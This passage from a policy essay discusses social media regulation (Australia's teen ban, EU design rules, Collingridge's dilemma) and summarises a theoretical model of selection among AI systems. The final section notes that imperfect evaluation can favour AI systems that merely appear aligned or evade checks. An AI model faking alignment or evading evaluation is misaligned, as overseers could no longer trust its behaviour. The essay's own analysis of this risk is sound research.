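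The campus experiment also suggests that a half-enforced age limit could be worse for the children who obey it than no limit or a complete one. A limit could free children from a trap if most of their friends left social media too. With four in five still using it, a child who obeys may be offline while the others carry on. This is only an inference, since the experiment was about American students, but the regulator could check it by comparing children who left with most of their class and children who left nearly alone.

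The Australian government has responded by enforcing its teen social media ban more strictly. It doubled the maximum fine to A$99 million and is preparing to sue some of the biggest platforms, according to HeadTopics' *Reddit challenges Australia teen social media ban in High Court*. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology and Cornell University argue that stricter age checks would make more people hand over identity documents and push children towards less moderated sites. The researchers would regulate addictive design and data collection instead.

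In November 2026, Reddit and a libertarian group asked Australia's High Court to strike down the country's social media age law for restricting political communication. Reddit's lawyer said that a government worried about particular features should regulate those features. Government lawyers replied that the law protects children from risks that include addictive use, lost sleep and depression, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law*. Neither side can appeal the court's decision. Other governments are watching. The UK plans an age limit of 16, but France's top court blocked one of 15.

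### Europe and the United States

The European Union has concentrated on design. The European Commission's 2026 findings against TikTok and Meta's apps were preliminary, so the firms can respond and offer changes before a final decision. Under the Digital Services Act, that decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If a firm has to switch off endless scrolling, the Commission should ask it to do so in some countries a few months before others. That would give the first good estimate of the feature's effect on a whole population.

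American policy is more scattered. Social media companies have settled lawsuits for billions of dollars in total without admitting wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*. Settlements act on the selection pressure by making a harmful design more expensive, but they don't establish that the design caused the harm. The competition case against Meta failed. In Congress, the Kids Off Social Media Act would bar children under 13 from social media and those under 17 from personalised recommendations, but it was still a bill in June 2026. The states have moved faster. Nine had passed laws on minors' use of social media by late 2025, and 34 restricted or banned phones in schools by early 2026.

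### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects all of these decisions. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people, firms and laws depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In January 2018, for example, Facebook could have changed its new ranking weights in an afternoon, but it didn't yet know how publishers would respond. By the time it knew, it was judging other changes by the same metric.

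Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Invented numbers show why. Suppose a feature may be doing 100 units of harm a year, and a trial will settle the question in one year. A regulator can change the default now, which costs 10 units if the feature turns out to be harmless. Or it can pass a ban, which in that case costs users 80 units a year and takes five years to repeal, 400 units in all. Suppose also that either step would prevent the harm. Acting now is better than waiting for the trial if the probability of harm is above

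cost of a mistake / (cost of a mistake + harm prevented by not waiting)

That is 10/110, or 9%, for the default and 400/500, or 80%, for the ban. If the ban expires after a year unless the legislature renews it, the figure drops to 80/180, or 44%.

This supports taking reversible steps when early signs appear, and waiting for causal evidence before taking binding ones. Any of the four early signs, such as rapid copying or a reward that differs from what people say they want, can justify recording which version came from which, releasing a change to a few users first, holding an older version in reserve, or changing a default. A permanent ban or a heavy tax should wait for evidence from an experiment, or something close to one.

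The rule has an exception when delay would make a ban much harder to pass, which is the other half of the dilemma. Suppose that if the regulator waits a year, the industry will be strong enough to block any ban for ten years. Waiting then risks 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, and the ban is worth passing at a probability of only 29%. But people who want a ban will always say that it will be impossible later. They should have to show what is about to make it impossible, such as a merger or a standard that rivals are adopting, and why a temporary measure couldn't prevent that.

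Australia passed a binding ban on social media for under-16s on mostly correlational evidence. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* quotes Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who began the campaign for the law, as saying that part of the aim was "to get in early to stop it before the rot sets in". The ban applies early in a child's life, but it came long after social media was established. The law includes a two-year evaluation. But Malinauskas first planned a limit for South Australia alone, and if his state had started a year before the others, researchers could have compared its children with children elsewhere. The country would have learned more, with only a short delay for the other states.

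The evidence for ranking rules is stronger, and the remedy is milder. Two field experiments with different methods found that ranking hostile posts lower reduces polarisation slightly. The effect may be too small to justify a law that prescribes a ranking formula, but it justifies asking each large platform to test such a rule on whole regions and publish the results.

### How accurately people must reward helpful AI

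People could try to influence selection among AI systems directly by supporting the systems that serve them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) works out when this would succeed.

In this model, a *lineage* is a family of AI systems that share the same weights and infrastructure. Each copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, which counts as aligned behaviour, or spends everything on making more copies. In each generation, a shared failure hits the whole lineage with probability p. People then restore a copy with probability s if it served them and 1 − s if it didn't, so s measures how accurately they tell the two apart.

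Serving people has a cost in normal times but works as insurance against failures. A lineage does best in the long run with a mixture of both behaviours, provided that people are accurate enough. If restoration is the only help they give, selection favours some aligned behaviour only when s is above

((1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p)

where h_A/h_H is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it.

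Suppose failures happen in 2% of generations, service takes 10% of resources, and the systems can't restore themselves. The minimum accuracy is 0.118/0.138, or about 86%. The favoured share of aligned behaviour is zero at 85% accuracy, 8% at 90%, and only 20% when people never make a mistake. If the systems can restore themselves a tenth as well as people can restore them, the minimum rises to about 93%. Once they can do it about a fifth as well, no accuracy is high enough.

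Rewards in normal times make the requirement less strict. Selection favours fully aligned behaviour if (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. With the same 10% cost, the reward must be at least about 11% at 95% accuracy and 50% at 60% accuracy. At 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance, no reward is large enough.

If people can't judge behaviour perfectly, a very strong penalty can favour systems that merely appear aligned or evade the check. Accurate checking is also expensive, and everyone has a reason to leave it to others because its benefits reach people who didn't pay for it, which is a good argument for public funding. Lo and Zhao conclude that people should set up accurate evaluation while they still control which systems spread, since aligned behaviour that depends on restrictions fades after the restrictions end.

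The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured p, c or s for real systems. The 86% also depends on how long a generation lasts. But firms and governments can estimate a test's accuracy before they base payments on it. If they don't, they may pay for a reward scheme that has no effect on which systems spread.
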